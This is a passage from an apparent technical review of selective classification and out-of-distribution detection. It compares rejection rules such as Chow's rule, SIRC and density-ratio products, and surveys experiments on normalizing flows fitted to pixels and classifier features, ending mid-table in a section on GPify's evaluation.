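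Narasimhan and colleagues instead limit the share of all inputs that the system may reject. This limit acts like a penalty on each rejection, so it leads to the same sum. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) derives a similar rule for three other selection problems. In these problems, the best selector thresholds a weighted average of an aleatoric term and an epistemic term, with at least half the weight on the epistemic term.

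### Chow's rule and density-ratio rejection

If there are no OOD inputs, μ is 0 and the system should decline when r(x) > ε1. This is Chow's rule (1970). With a rejection cost of 0.3, it declines every prediction with an MSP below 0.7. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) stresses that the score here should be the chance of error, not the entropy, a common measure of how spread out the class probabilities are. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a higher entropy than 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, but a lower chance of error (0.4 against 0.5).

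If wrong answers on ID inputs carry no penalty, the best rule no longer depends on r, and the system should reject x when g(x) > ε1/μ. The task is then pure OOD detection, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule catches more OOD inputs while rejecting the same share of ID inputs.

Neither rule is enough when both kinds of mistake matter. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the MSP can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions when a class is missing from the training data. Suppose the missing class is penguins. One photograph has a 45% chance of showing a spitz, 45% a fox and 10% a penguin, while another has chances of 5%, 5% and 90%. A perfect two-class softmax gives spitz and fox 0.5 each for both photographs, because it depends only on the ratio of their probabilities.

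Franc and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with one-dimensional data whose densities are all known. Three ID classes follow normal distributions centred on −1, 1 and 3, and the OOD inputs form a tight cluster also centred on 3. The rule must accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. No threshold on r alone achieves this, because the classifier's confidence is quite high around 3. A threshold on g alone does, with an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted ID inputs. The best combination of r and g lowers the error rate to 13.3%.

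### The charge against SIRC

SIRC multiplies 1 − MSP by a factor that grows as a second score falls. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the best rule doesn't have this form, so SIRC is in general suboptimal. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reach the same conclusion for the objective that Xia and Bouganis had used to motivate SIRC. That objective is

(1 − α) · error rate on accepted ID inputs + α · share of OOD inputs accepted

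where α sets the relative importance of the two terms and the system must accept at least a share T of ID inputs. The best rule again thresholds r + μg, now with μ = αT/(1 − α). If the two terms count equally and the system must accept 90% of ID inputs, μ is 0.9.

SIRC goes wrong mainly when r is close to zero. For example, with the costs in the earlier example, an input with r = 0.0001 and g = 4 has a sum of about 0.70, so the system should decline it. SIRC would have to multiply r by 3,000 to score this input as being as doubtful as an ordinary ID input with r = 0.3.

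The argument assumes the true r and g are available. When Franc and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary OOD scores in place of g, SIRC sometimes performed better than the sum.

### When a product is optimal

The objection to SIRC does not apply to every product. Suppose again that declining costs ε whether the input is ID or OOD, and that every wrong answer costs 1. The derivation here starts from Franc and colleagues' cost-based theorem, but they do not give it themselves. With ε1 = ε3 = ε and ε2 = 1, the system should accept x when

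r(x) + (1 − ε) · λ · g(x) < ε

Subtracting each side from 1 and rearranging gives

1 − r(x) > (1 − ε) · [1 + λ · g(x)]

By Bayes' rule, p(in | x) is 1/[1 + λ · g(x)]. Dividing both sides by 1 + λ · g(x) therefore gives

p(in | x) · [1 − r(x)] > 1 − ε

The left side is the joint probability from the previous section, the probability that an answer is right if every answer to an OOD input counts as wrong. The result is again Chow's rule, applied to the whole mixture of inputs.

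The next table shows the two inputs with an MSP of 0.9 again, assuming 20% OOD data and ε = 0.3. An input is accepted if the sum is below 0.3 or, equivalently, if the product is above 0.7.

| g(x) | p(in \| x) | Sum | Product | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.12 | 0.88 | accept |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.45 | reject |

The sum and the product accept the same inputs at this value of ε, but they can rank inputs differently. The weight in the sum, μ = (1 − ε)λ, depends on ε. If the rejection cost falls from 0.3 to 0.1, μ rises from 0.175 to 0.225, and every score has to be recomputed. For the product, only the threshold changes. With these costs, a single product is therefore optimal for every value of ε, while a sum with a fixed μ generally isn't.

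With other costs, the plain product can fail. Suppose answering an OOD input costs 5 instead of 1, so μ is 4.7 × 0.25 = 1.175. An input with r = 0.1 and g = 0.2 has a sum of 0.335, so the system should decline, but its product is 0.86, well above 0.7. We can correct the product by computing p(in | x) with a larger λ, as if OOD inputs were more common than they are. The required value is λ(ε2 − ε3)/(1 − ε1), or 1.68, which lowers the product to 0.67. This partly supports Meinke and Hein's view that λ should reflect harm, although the resulting p(in | x) is no longer a true probability.

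The product above multiplies two measures of confidence, so a low value of either can be enough to reject an input. SIRC instead multiplies two measures of doubt, so it can accept an input because one measure is low, even if the other is high.

With suitable settings, the two formulas contain the same bracket. If the OOD density is flat, SIRC's second score is the flow's log-likelihood, and SIRC's parameter b is 1, then the right value of a makes SIRC's second bracket equal to 1 + λ · g(x), which is 1/p(in | x). SIRC then ranks inputs by r(x)/p(in | x), treating low values as safe. The input with g = 4 gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, while an unmistakably ID input with an MSP of 0.75 gets 0.25. SIRC therefore ranks the first input as safer, even though its chance of a correct answer is 0.45 and the second input's is 0.75.

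GPify is closer to the optimal product because it multiplies two measures of confidence. But it uses a percentile in place of p(in | x) and subtracts 1/C from the MSP, so the derivation does not apply to its ranking.

The theorem also does not justify a weighted sum of the MSP and the log-likelihood, because the best rule contains the density ratio rather than its logarithm. If the OOD density is flat, g is proportional to 1/p(x | in), so a fall of 10 in the log-likelihood multiplies μg by about 22,000. In the weighted sum, the same fall subtracts a fixed amount, however rare the input already was.

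### What ID data cannot reveal

Both the sum and the product require g, whose numerator is the OOD density, and ID data contain no information about that density. Franc and colleagues prove in *SCOD* that this makes the problem unlearnable from ID data alone without assumptions about the distributions.

Franc and colleagues use the standard PAC ("probably approximately correct") definition of learning. Once someone chooses how close to optimal the result must be and how much risk of failure is acceptable, a single number of training examples must be enough for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions. They prove that no algorithm can achieve this when it has at least two different acceptance rules to choose from. To do so, they match each SCOD problem with an OOD detection problem that has the same best rule. A near-optimal solution to the SCOD problem would also be near-optimal for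 the matching problem, which earlier work had proved to be unlearnable.

For example, suppose half of the ID photographs show animals on snow and half show animals on grass, and the classifier is right on 90% of each. Half of all future inputs will be OOD, and the OOD inputs will be either all on snow or all on grass. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and declining has a loss of 0.3.

If the OOD photographs are all on snow, only 30% of answers on snow will be right, so the system should decline photographs on snow and answer those on grass. If they are all on grass, it should do the opposite. The ID data are identical in the two cases, so no amount of them can help anyone choose between these rules. Declining everything gives an average loss per input 0.05 higher than the best rule in either case, and any other policy does worse than declining everything in at least one case.

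The theorem rules out a guarantee for all distributions, not success on particular ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) identifies some settings in which OOD detection is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study which assumptions are strong enough:

- It isn't enough that the ID and OOD regions never overlap.
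- If a gap wider than a known distance separates the regions, detection is learnable. One can accept everything within that distance of a training example.
- Regions without overlap are also learnable if either density is smooth, with a known limit on how abruptly it can change.
- Another sufficient condition is that the ID data have a density on a convex region (one without holes or dents) that contains no OOD inputs.

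If we know a limit on the size of the ID region, we also know in advance how many examples are enough in the gap and smoothness cases, but not in the convex case. All three positive results assume no overlap, so they don't cover a penguin whose feature vector lands in the middle of the spitz cluster.

#### The assumption behind a flow

A good flow trained on enough ID data may estimate p(x | in) very accurately, but rejecting low-density inputs still assumes a flat OOD density, as the previous section explained. *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) shows that under this assumption, rejecting inputs with low p-values, such as GPify's percentiles, detects the most anomalies possible at a given false-alarm rate.

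Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that under a flat OOD density, ranking by ID density gives the best possible AUROC for separating ID from OOD inputs. Their argument needs only a weaker condition, that the ratio of OOD to ID density depends on x only through the ID density and falls as that density rises. They suspect that some change of coordinates can always make the OOD density flat, but leave this to future work. Even if they are right, finding those coordinates would require knowing something about the OOD inputs. A flat density also needs a bounded region to integrate to 1, whereas the density of a flow with a Gaussian base extends over the whole feature space.

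The assumption can fail badly, as in Franc and colleagues' number-line example. The OOD cluster sits at 3, close to the peak of the ID density, so an input there has a higher density than about 86% of ID inputs. Its MSP is 0.91, and GPify would score it 0.83 with a perfect density estimate. But 25% of inputs are OOD and the density ratio at 3 is about 5, so the true chance of a right answer is 0.34.

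### Learning the density ratio from unlabelled inputs

A deployed system receives a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, and g can be learned from this mixture without labelling it. *SCOD* (Franc et al.) proposes POSCOD, which trains a second classifier to distinguish a set of ID inputs from a set of unlabelled inputs collected during deployment.

Suppose a share π of the unlabelled inputs is OOD, and let m(x) be the density of x in the mixture divided by its density among ID inputs. Then

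m(x) = (1 − π) + π · g(x), so g(x) = [m(x) − (1 − π)] / π

If the two sets are equally large, m(x) is the odds that x came from the unlabelled set, and the second classifier estimates these odds. If 20% of the unlabelled set is OOD, odds of 1.6 give g = (1.6 − 0.8)/0.2 = 4, and odds of 0.82 give g = 0.1.

The odds cannot fall below 1 − π, here 0.8, because the unlabelled set contains ID inputs even where there are no OOD inputs. A standard sigmoid lets the odds fall to zero. POSCOD uses a sigmoid with a floor and learns the floor's height from the data, which also gives an estimate of π. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate π from a separate set of inputs that are certain to be ID, where m(x) should equal 1 − π. In their experiments, this set is a random sample of ordinary ID data.

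POSCOD replaces the assumption of a flat OOD density with two others. The first is that the sigmoid with a floor fits the data. The fit is exact if the ID and OOD features follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, and it may be good enough in other cases. The second is that no part of the OOD distribution is a copy of the ID distribution. If 30% of OOD images were indistinguishable from ID images, the method would count them as ID and underestimate π.

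The estimate of g remains valid if the share of OOD inputs later changes, but the kind of OOD input should stay the same. When Narasimhan and colleagues tested on different OOD images from those in the unlabelled set, their method for mixed data often did worse than their method for ID data alone.

Unlabelled inputs could also supply the histogram of OOD percentiles that the previous section's formula needs to turn GPify's percentile into a probability. If 20% of the mixture is OOD, ID inputs with percentiles of 0.05 or less make up 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of the mixture. If 20% of the mixture has percentiles in that range, an input there has a 0.04/0.20 = 20% chance of being ID. Multiplying this chance by the MSP gives an estimate of the optimal product. This estimate would still miss OOD inputs with ordinary percentiles.

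### Correct against incorrect predictions

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, avoid the division into ID and OOD. They apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to a different pair of hypotheses, that the prediction is right and that it is wrong. The best score is then the likelihood ratio

p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where p_c is the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w is the density of those it gets wrong. Among all rules that reject a given share of right predictions, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones.

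By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio rises with the chance that the prediction is right. When every answer to an OOD input is wrong, that chance is p(in | x) · [1 − r(x)], so the ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the product derived above. Under covariate shift, the focus of Heng and Soh, the two can differ because the chance of correctly recognizing a spitz in a sketch raises the likelihood ratio but not the product. Their ratio counts all wrong answers equally, so it isn't the best score if answering an OOD input is worse than confusing a fox with a spitz.

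Since p_c and p_w are unknown, each practical score needs its own assumptions. Heng and Soh show that the MSP is optimal if it equals the probability of a correct prediction at every x, but this condition does not hold for the penguin.

They also propose two scores that compare a new feature vector with those of training examples the classifier got right and those it got wrong. Δ-MDS uses Mahalanobis distances, which measure distance relative to the spread of each group, and is optimal if both groups follow Gaussian distributions. Δ-KNN uses the distance to the k-th nearest example in each group. It doesn't assume a particular distribution, but it is proven optimal only in the limit, as both groups grow without bound and k grows more slowly than they do.

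Both scores require labelled examples of wrong predictions, which may be scarce for an accurate classifier. Heng and Soh define p_w to include mistakes on shifted inputs, but they estimate it from training data, which may contain no such inputs, so the non-learnability problem remains. For example, if all the known mistakes are foxes labelled as spitzes, they are little help in predicting where penguins will land.

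Heng and Soh get their best results by adding one of these distance scores to a score based on the logits. If each score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, adding them multiplies the ratios. The sum is optimal if the true densities factor in the same way, as they do when the two scores provide independent evidence about whether the prediction is right. Scores computed by the same network are unlikely to be independent. If each score gives a likelihood ratio of 3 but one merely repeats the other, adding them gives a ratio of 9, when the correct ratio is still 3.

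## Experiments on the flow alone: does density fall on unfamiliar inputs?

GPify can lower its confidence in an OOD input only if the flow gives that input a low density. Flows fitted to pixels often give some unfamiliar images higher densities than images like those in training. Flows fitted to feature vectors do much better, but their performance depends heavily on the network that computes the features.

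Most results in this section are AUROCs for separating ID from OOD inputs by density, which can be converted into GPify's percentiles. The average percentile of OOD inputs is the chance that a random OOD input has a higher density than a random ID input, which is one minus the AUROC. An AUROC of 90% therefore means an average percentile of 0.10 for OOD inputs, compared with 0.50 for ID inputs.

### Flows trained on pixels

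In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow made of coupling layers, on several image sets and then computed the likelihood of images from other sets. They reported bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. A flow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, gave 2.958 bits per dimension on new pictures of clothes but 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave 3.464 on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images each have 3,072 pixel values, so the log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits per image higher on SVHN.

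House numbers also had higher likelihoods than CelebA's celebrity portraits under a flow trained on CelebA, and higher likelihoods than ImageNet photographs under a flow trained on ImageNet. The effect is asymmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers, as it should.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports AUROCs for the same kind of test with RealNVP and Glow. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) repeats it with ResFlow, a newer flow built from invertible residual networks instead of coupling layers.

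| Training images | Unfamiliar images | RealNVP | Glow | ResFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0% | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 10.8% | 13.3% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0% | 52.9% | 63.5% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 99.99% | 99.96% | 97.9% |

An AUROC of 6.0% means that house numbers have an average density percentile of 0.94. If GPify used this flow with a ten-class classifier, and both images had an MSP of 0.95, a house number at that percentile would score 0.90, while a typical CIFAR-10 image would score 0.53. The density term would make the combined score worse than softmax alone.

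Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. The Gaussian term in the change-of-variables formula was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the determinant term was higher and outweighed it. They then trained a flow whose determinant is the same for every image, and it still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference. Images of a single constant colour received the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 flow.

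### Why simple images get high densities

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result for their constant-determinant flow to variance. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them in all three colour channels, so in their words it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Greying the images in either set, which brings every pixel closer to the middle of the range, raised their likelihood.

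OOD inputs can receive higher densities than ID inputs even when the model of the ID data is perfect. Suppose each ID coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while each OOD coordinate follows one with mean 0 and standard deviation ½. The average log density under the true ID distribution is −1.42 per coordinate for ID data and −1.04 for OOD data. With 3,072 independent coordinates, the log density of an OOD image is about 1,150 higher on average, and almost every OOD image has a higher density than almost every ID image.

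Kim and Yoon describe the problem in terms of the entropy, or spread, of the two image distributions. They start from an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022:

average ID log-likelihood − average OOD log-likelihood = KL(OOD, model) − KL(ID, model) + H(OOD) − H(ID)

H is the entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model matches a distribution exactly and grows as the match gets worse. In the example with normal distributions, the right side is 0.32 − 0 + 0.73 − 1.42, or about −0.37 per coordinate. The OOD data fit the model worse, which contributes 0.32, but their lower entropy contributes −0.69. The identity holds for any data, so it is not enough to predict a reversal. That also requires knowing how badly the OOD data fit the model, which is unknown before they arrive.

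#### What coupling layers learn

Kirichenko and colleagues explain why a flow may assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images. When a coupling layer scales up half of the pixels, the log-determinant rises, which increases the likelihood. But large scale factors also push the output far into the tail of the Gaussian, unless the shift, which depends on the other half, has first cancelled most of each pixel's value. The layer therefore achieves a high likelihood by accurately predicting the pixels it scales from the other half.

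Suppose a pixel has the value 0.50, and the layer predicts 0.49 from its neighbours. Multiplying the error of 0.01 by 100 gives 1, which lowers the Gaussian term of the log density by 0.5, while the scale factor adds log 100, or 4.6. If the layer had predicted 0.30, the same factor would turn the error into 20 and lower the Gaussian term by 200.

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours whatever a photograph shows, so a layer that has learned this from pictures of clothes also works on pictures of digits. It works best on large patches of one colour, which are common in pictures of house numbers.

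Kirichenko and colleagues also tested layers that each predicted one half of the image from the other, so they could not use neighbouring pixels. A three-layer flow trained on clothes still reconstructed both halves of a handwritten digit almost perfectly in its last two layers. The first layer had encoded the top half of the digit into the bottom half, and the second layer had decoded it. Narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers limited this encoding, and the flow then correctly gave clothes higher density than digits. The same change helped a flow trained on CelebA faces, but house numbers still received slightly higher density than faces.

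Flows can be trained to separate image sets. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA. It did both, but images of house numbers still got about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. The researchers also prove that for any bounded density, there is another that has the same value at every training image but is as high as one likes at any finite set of other images. A high training likelihood therefore doesn't limit how high the density can be at a particular unfamiliar image.

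The coupling-layer account cannot fully explain the reversal, because ResFlow has no coupling layers and does even worse on house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues also found the reversal in two kinds of generative model that are not flows. Still, the coupling-layer account fits well with the entropy account, because local prediction keeps the KL term for house numbers small, and their low entropy then determines the sign.

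#### Correcting the likelihood with noise

If low entropy is the problem, adding noise to the OOD images should help. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to the house numbers only, and the AUROC approached 100% once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01. A deployed system doesn't know which inputs are OOD, so their method, SPEM, adds noise to every image in proportion to how unfamiliar it looks to a separate pretrained network. With λ as the highest cosine similarity between the image's features and those of any stored ID image, the noise has standard deviation

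0.4 · (1 − λ)

An image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise of 0.02, and one with a similarity of 0.60 gets 0.16. The flow then computes the likelihood of the noisy image. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 2.6% to 99.2%.

Most of this improvement comes from the similarity. Ranking images by λ without the flow gave 99.5% on that pair and did at least as well as SPEM on nine of the ten pairs tested. Feeding the flow noise of a matching strength without the image gave 99.4%. Kim and Yoon conclude that the flow's likelihood mainly reflects entropy, and they do not claim that SPEM beats λ.

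Another test used SVHN as the ID data and artificial similarities that separated ID from OOD inputs only moderately well. SPEM reached 82% against CIFAR-10, compared with 76% for the similarities alone, so the flow helped. But the same type of flow had scored 99.7% on this pair without any added noise. So although SPEM can correct a flow's reversed ranking when the similarities are good, it can also make a correct ranking worse when they are poor.

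#### Newer density models on pixels

The reversal persists in better generative models. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, computed likelihoods with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into data gradually. Tracing an image back to noise gives its density through a continuous version of the change-of-variables formula. After training on CIFAR-10 pixels, the model still assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

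Flow matching is a related method that trains a network to output the velocity at which points should move from noise to data. In *FlowGuard*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) used it on CIFAR-10 pixels to detect the synthetic images that attackers send to a classifier to copy it. The AUROC was 92% for images from one attack and 100% for another, although the chosen threshold also blocked 17% of genuine images. Each test used 200 synthetic and 200 genuine images, and none used natural OOD images such as house numbers. These results suggest that pixel likelihood can catch some artificial inputs, but Schwarzer and colleagues warn that users must check whether unfamiliar images get lower or higher likelihood than their own data.

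In a small example from *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the data lie on a circle in a plane, and a third, irrelevant coordinate stretches by an amount that depends on the position in the plane. The usual density calculation includes this stretching, so many points off the circle get densities that are too high. Restricting the calculation to the plane removes the error. The irrelevant direction was built in by hand, so the example doesn't show how often this error occurs with real images.

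### Flows trained on feature vectors

Kirichenko and colleagues also fitted RealNVP to 1,792 features from an EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the AUROC against SVHN (house numbers) rose from 6.0% to 73.3%. The other five pairings of CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN all gave at least 99.98%. Shorter vectors are unlikely to explain the improvement, because the images themselves had only 3,072 values. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute it to the features describing objects more than individual pixels.

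Reversals also seem to be less common in tables of measurements than in images. Kirichenko and colleagues got AUROCs of 71% to 88% on two physics datasets. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the premise that reversals are rare in such data.

Later detectors mostly fit the flow to features instead of raw images. *Multi-Flow* (2025), which detects defects in manufactured parts, fits its flow to the output of a frozen pretrained network because flows on raw images had done poorly at this task. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) similarly fits its flow to features from a ResNet18 classifier.

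#### Starting from a Gaussian

In *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, Zisselman and Tamar (2020) asked whether a flow improves on a simple Gaussian model of the features. The strongest earlier method fitted one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance and scored inputs by Mahalanobis distance. A flow with only linear layers is equivalent to a Gaussian, so Zisselman and Tamar began with the Gaussian solution and added coupling layers that initially changed nothing. Training could then move away from the Gaussian only where this improved the fit. They trained a separate flow for each class at several layers of the classifier and combined the layers' scores with learned weights.

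For a ResNet trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, replacing the Gaussian with flows raised the AUROC against LSUN's indoor and outdoor scenes from 66.2% to 87.2%. About five points of this gain came from slightly altering each test image to raise its likelihood before scoring it. Tuning for these results used only ID images and adversarial versions of them. Tuning with real OOD images raised the AUROC to 98.2% for the Gaussian and 99.0% for the flows, so in this test access to OOD examples mattered more than the choice of density model.

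The design has done less well on harder tests. *FlowCon* (Aathreya and Canavan, 2024) retrained it on a ResNet18, and it averaged 95.6% for CIFAR-10 against six clearly different image sets. Against CIFAR-100, whose classes are more similar, it got 76.4%, while the MSP got 86.5%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, it got 58.3%, not much better than guessing.

The paper's own method, FlowCon, trains one flow for all classes, with an extra loss that pulls each class into its own cluster. It reached 94.0% and 82.8% on the same two tests. Its score is the density in the flow's output space under the best-fitting class, without the determinant, so these results are not evidence about the density that GPify uses. On a WideResNet with 128 features, FlowCon scored below the MSP on both tests.

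#### Where a plain feature flow gains and loses

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) ran the closest test of GPify's density term outside the GPify paper, in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*. They left the classifier unchanged and fitted a single Glow flow to its last feature vectors, without class labels or OOD images. They compared the flow with the MSP, the energy score and other methods.

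| Classifier and ID data | OOD images | MSP | Energy | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 88.6% | 87.1% | 96.1% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.9% | 88.4% | 85.9% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Textures | 80.5% | 86.8% | 98.2% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | iNaturalist | 88.4% | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | SUN | 81.6% | 86.6% | 78.6% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Places | 80.5% | 84.0% | 72.5% |
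| Swin-T, ImageNet | Textures | 81.7% | 78.1% | 92.9% |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | iNaturalist | 89.9% | 85.1% | 92.2% |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | SUN | 81.3% | 73.3% | 82.0% |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | Places | 80.3% | 70.6% | 77.0% |

The flow is much better than the energy score on house numbers and on Textures (close-ups of surface patterns). With ResNet50, it does worse than both other scores on the plants and animals of iNaturalist and on the scenes of SUN and Places. With Swin-T, a transformer, it outperforms the energy score on all four sets. Whether the flow outperforms the energy score can therefore depend on the classifier.

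The ResNet50 results are more worrying for a combined score. An AUROC of 72.5% on Places means an average OOD percentile of about 0.28, so many of these images would keep a good part of their softmax confidence. The flow could still improve a combined score if it detects OOD images that the MSP misses, but separate AUROCs cannot show whether it does.

#### Normalizing the feature vectors

Cook and colleagues divide each feature vector by its length before fitting the flow. They argue that its direction describes what the image shows, while its length, which scales all the logits, mainly reflects the classifier's confidence. An unusually clear photograph of a cat may have an unusually long feature vector, and a flow fitted to the raw vectors would then assign it a low density.

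Suppose ID vectors have an average length of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. If a very clear cat has a vector of length 15, it is five standard deviations from the average, while a penguin with a vector of length 7 is only three away. Judged by length alone, the cat is more unusual than the penguin.

With ResNet18, normalizing raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 57.7% to 85.9%. With ResNet50, it raised the AUROC for iNaturalist from 49.8% to 81.8%. With Swin-T, it improved results on Textures and iNaturalist but lowered the AUROC on Places by 2.5 points. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) independently supports normalizing for Gaussian models. OOD images with short feature vectors went undetected before normalization, and the features fitted the Gaussian assumption better afterwards.

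Normalizing discards a vector's length, but the combined score still depends on length through the MSP. Normalizing also creates a more technical problem, because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, which has no volume. A flow can raise their likelihood without limit by concentrating density on that surface, where normalized OOD vectors also lie.

This may partly explain why long training hurt. In Cook and colleagues' experiments, the likelihood of OOD images rose along with that of ID images, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 96.1% at epoch 0 to 84.4% at epoch 999. The AUROC began to fall well before the likelihood of held-out ID images stopped improving, so ordinary early stopping would not have prevented the drop. The best stopping point also varied with the OOD data, which a user may not have. Cook and colleagues used a single epoch throughout.

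A better density model is not necessarily a better detector. RealNVP, the simplest of the three flows compared, did best on CIFAR-100 with 86.3%, while the more accurate Residual Flow got 80.3%. *MATCH* (2026) gives a similar example from industrial inspection. Its flow-matching model averaged 1.83 bits per dimension, against 160.5 for a RealNVP baseline. The flow-matching model fit the data far better and was also the better detector, but the RealNVP baseline still beat some other methods.

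### OOD inputs with ordinary features

When a penguin's feature vector is among those of ordinary spitzes, the MSP cannot make up for the flow's failure to detect the penguin as unfamiliar, because the MSP depends on the same vector. If the penguin's vector is identical to a spitz's, GPify must give the two photographs the same score, however good the flow is.

Overlap between the feature vectors of ID and OOD images limits the AUROC. Suppose 30% of OOD images have feature vectors distributed exactly like those of ID images, and a detector separates the other 70% perfectly. The detector performs at chance on the 30%, so the best possible AUROC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%.

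A low AUROC doesn't prove that the features overlap, though, because the flow may rank them badly. With ResNet50 on iNaturalist, for example, the energy score reached 90.6% and the flow reached 81.8%. The energy score depends only on the feature vector, so the vector contained information about these images that the density did not capture. Some of that information may have been in the vector's length, which the flow never received, but a flow given the full vectors did no better than guessing.

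Ding and colleagues' experiments are clearer evidence that the results depend on the features. They fitted the same kind of diffusion model to ImageNet features from three networks trained without labels and averaged the AUROC over four OOD sets. They also tried a much simpler score, the distance to the nearest training features.

| Network | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
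| MAE | 63.8% | 66.6% |
| DINO | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| DINOv2 | 93.2% | 93.1% |

The result depends much more on the network, which changes it by up to 29 points, than on the score, which changes it by less than three. On iNaturalist, both scores were below 50% with MAE and at least 99% with DINOv2. But DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, some of which may have resembled the OOD images, while the other two networks were trained on roughly a million. The comparison therefore doesn't show which property of the network is responsible for the difference.

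Overlap is most likely when the new classes resemble the old ones. Aathreya and Canavan plotted their flow's outputs and found OOD images inside the clusters of similar ID classes. Järve and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to ResNet-18 features and got 86.9% with CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, but only 73.1% with the two swapped. With 100 classes in the training data, a new class is more likely to resemble at least one of them.

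Across 80 ImageNet classifiers, Cook and colleagues found that the flow's AUROC against Textures was higher when the features of each class formed tight clusters (a correlation of 0.72) and lower when the features spread over more of the sphere (−0.68). Cluster tightness had almost no relation to classification accuracy, but classifiers with more widely spread features tended to be more accurate (0.50), so choosing the most accurate classifier may make the density term worse. Textures was the easiest of the four OOD sets for their flow, and the classifiers that work best on it may not be the best ones for detecting unfamiliar animals.

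## Experiments on selective classification: does the combined score reject the right inputs?

GPify in its recommended form ranks inputs at most 1.5 AUROC points better than the better of its two component scores on three of the four classifiers in its main test. On the fourth, a ResNet34, it gains 11 points at separating ID from OOD images, which is hard to explain. Other methods that combine confidence scores without a flow also achieve mostly small gains, which depend heavily on the kind of OOD image.

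### GPify's test

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues drew 150 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random and used 100 as ID classes and 50 as OOD classes. They used 4,000 of the 5,000 ID photographs in ImageNet's validation set for the flow and the other 1,000 for the final test, along with all 2,500 OOD photographs from the validation set.

The ID and OOD classes come from the same collection, so their images share a photographic style, and some OOD classes may closely resemble ID classes. For example, a random draw could easily put one terrier breed in the ID group and a different one in the OOD group. This makes the test harder than distinguishing images of animals from images of house numbers.

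Two of the classifiers are convolutional networks (ResNet34 and EfficientNet-B0) and two are transformers (ViT-B16 and Swin-B). The researchers knew of no earlier work that fitted a flow to a transformer's features, although Cook and colleagues had done so with Swin-T in 2024.

The table gives AUROCs in percent. "SIRC" here is the version that combines the MSP with the flow's log-likelihood, so it differs from GPify only in the formula for combining them. The last three columns show GPify with three reference sets: the flow's training data, samples from the flow with a standard deviation s of 1, and samples with s tuned for each classifier.

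| Classifier | Comparison | MSP | Flow | SIRC | GPify, training data | GPify, s = 1 | GPify, tuned s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | correct ID / wrong ID | 89.73 | 80.94 | 89.92 | 86.45 | 90.37 | 90.49 |
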